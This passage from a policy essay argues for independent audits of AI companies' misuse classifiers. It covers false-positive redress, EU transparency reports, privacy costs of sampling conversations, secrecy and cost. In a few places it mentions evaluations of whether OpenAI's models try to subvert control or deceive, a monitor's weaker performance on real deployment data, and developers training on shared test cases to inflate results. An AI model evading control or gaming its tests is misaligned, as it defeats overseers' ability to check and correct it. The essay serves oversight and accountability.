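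The test plan also leaves out part of the framework. The committee wanted agencies to ask whether a less intrusive or cheaper method could achieve the same purpose, so the auditor should compare the classifier with a simple method, such as a keyword filter combined with user reports. If the simple method finds nearly as many plans, scanning every conversation with a more elaborate system is harder to justify.

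The other gap is redress for false positives. The committee wanted someone to be responsible for finding them, correcting their effects quickly and using them to improve the system. Published appeal totals can't be used to measure how many wrongful bans a company reverses or how quickly. An auditor could measure both by having the company ban 100 test accounts that did nothing wrong, then appealing every ban.

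The framework sets no minimum level of effectiveness, because the committee thought that an acceptable level depends on the danger and on the burden a program imposes, and so can't be set in the abstract. Some of the framework's other requirements, such as yearly reports to Congress, have no direct equivalent at a private company.

Even a good framework may go unused. The committee noted that the government had largely failed to implement similar advice from earlier groups. The National Research Council found little evidence that anyone had effectively evaluated existing programs that searched databases for terrorist activity. TSA also kept adding SPOT officers before its validation study was finished.

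### What companies report in 2026

The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires some error reporting, through standard templates on how companies moderate content. According to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*, the templates cover the share of decisions made with full or partial automation, indicators of accuracy, and how many complaints led a company to reverse its decision. The largest services must also break down their accuracy indicators by EU language, which could reveal some of the disparities that an overall average hides.

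OpenAI and Anthropic have both filed reports. OpenAI's *Transparency Report 2025* includes a section on automated tools and safeguards. Anthropic's report, for May to December 2025, covers only Claude.ai, some aspects of which fall under the law. It therefore leaves out businesses that use Claude through their own software.

The required figures are useful, but they can't replace an audit, because a company calculates them itself and its figure for missed cases depends on how well it searched for them. Overall accuracy is especially uninformative for rare threats, since a classifier that never flagged anything would score almost 100 percent.

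The law requires outside audits only of the largest services. According to the accounting firm KPMG, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must have their compliance audited externally every year. Anthropic calculated that its EU user numbers fell well below that threshold in the six months to October 2025. Even an audited service could comply with the law without a very accurate misuse classifier.

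In 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute published principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse. They advise developers to state what a safeguard must achieve, gather evidence that it does, and plan how to reassess it after release. This advice is close to the first and last steps of the test plan, but developers can choose whether to follow it.

OpenAI has gone further in giving outsiders access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced that four organizations would assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The arrangements include a secure on-site workspace, rules for settling disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest, and terms for publishing results. However, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee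 level" access Sam Altman had promised.

At least two of the four assessments concern how the models themselves behave. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to subvert attempts to control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behavior such as deception. Neither is designed to count how many users OpenAI wrongly flags, but both show that OpenAI can give outsiders controlled access to sensitive work. It could presumably do the same for an audit of its misuse classifiers.

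OpenAI says its planned Community Safety Report will cover the effectiveness of its safeguards against violence and include examples and supporting data. But Rijo points out that OpenAI hasn't committed to particular measures, such as police referrals by country or the number of chats it ends automatically. The report would be much more useful if it gave the precision of flags and police referrals, an estimate of missed cases, and the method behind each figure.

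Companies can already separate their figures by detection method. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic made 15,079 reports of suspected child sexual exploitation to the US clearinghouse. It attributed 12,614 to matching files against known abuse material and 2,018 to a classifier that looks for new material. If it divided its account bans similarly, outsiders could at least see how many involved a misuse classifier.

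### Would an audit invade users' privacy?

The strongest objection to this kind of audit is that it requires strangers to read private conversations. Nearly all of the 30,000 unflagged conversations would come from people who had done nothing suspicious, and some would be about illness, marriage or abuse. The company would have to intrude on these people to protect other innocent users from wrongful flags.

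The auditor can reduce the harm by removing names, letting reviewers work only on secure computers, and deleting the conversations afterward. The National Research Council recommended logging who looks at personal data, and noted that an agency can keep these logs long after it deletes the data. Reviewers who know that someone may check the log have less reason to look up a neighbor.

Removing names doesn't make a conversation anonymous, because someone who describes their job, town and divorce may be easy to identify. Asking for volunteers would respect people's choices, but people planning attacks are unlikely to volunteer, so the sample would be of little use for finding cases the classifier missed. A language model could read most of the conversations instead of human reviewers, but it might miss the same plans as the classifier.

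Synthetic conversations avoid the problem entirely, and the committee recommended using synthetic data for research and development. But Reflection AI's monitor made more mistakes on real deployment records than on synthetic ones, so a company can't rely on synthetic data alone. Some customers keep their data in their own cloud accounts, as Anthropic now plans to allow. An auditor would need those customers' permission or would have to leave out their traffic.

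None of these answers is fully satisfactory, because the missed-case estimate improves only when someone reads more. A reasonable compromise is to read more when a flag has more serious consequences. A company that only blocks answers could rely mostly on planted cases and a small random sample. A company that reports people to the police has a better reason to read more, especially as the committee considered judgments about people's intentions a much greater threat to privacy than judgments about their capabilities.

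### Secrecy and cost

Publishing an audit could help attackers. If the audit shows that a classifier misses most threats in a certain language, they may switch to that language.

An auditor with confidential access can see the rules, scores and missed cases, then publish overall error rates without the details that would help someone evade the system. GAO did this with SPOT. An auditor could also wait to describe a serious weakness until the company has fixed it, as security researchers often do, provided the company can't delay forever.

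The public then has to trust the auditor, which is harder if the company chooses, pays and can dismiss them. Apollo negotiated a useful safeguard with OpenAI, the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so that readers can at least learn what an evaluator was not allowed to examine. A regulator could appoint the auditor instead, but some users would object even more to someone chosen by the government reading their conversations.

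Cost is a smaller problem for large companies. Having two people read 32,000 conversations for five minutes each would take about 5,300 hours, or nearly a year's work for three people. Companies could also share some test cases, although developers might train on them, which would inflate the results.

A small company may not be able to afford even that, and no company is likely to read the hundreds of thousands of conversations needed to support a strong claim about missed cases. A small company can still read a smaller sample and publish a wide range for the number of cases missed. If it can't afford to test whether its flags are accurate enough for bans or police reports, it can limit automated responses to those that do little harm when a flag is wrong.
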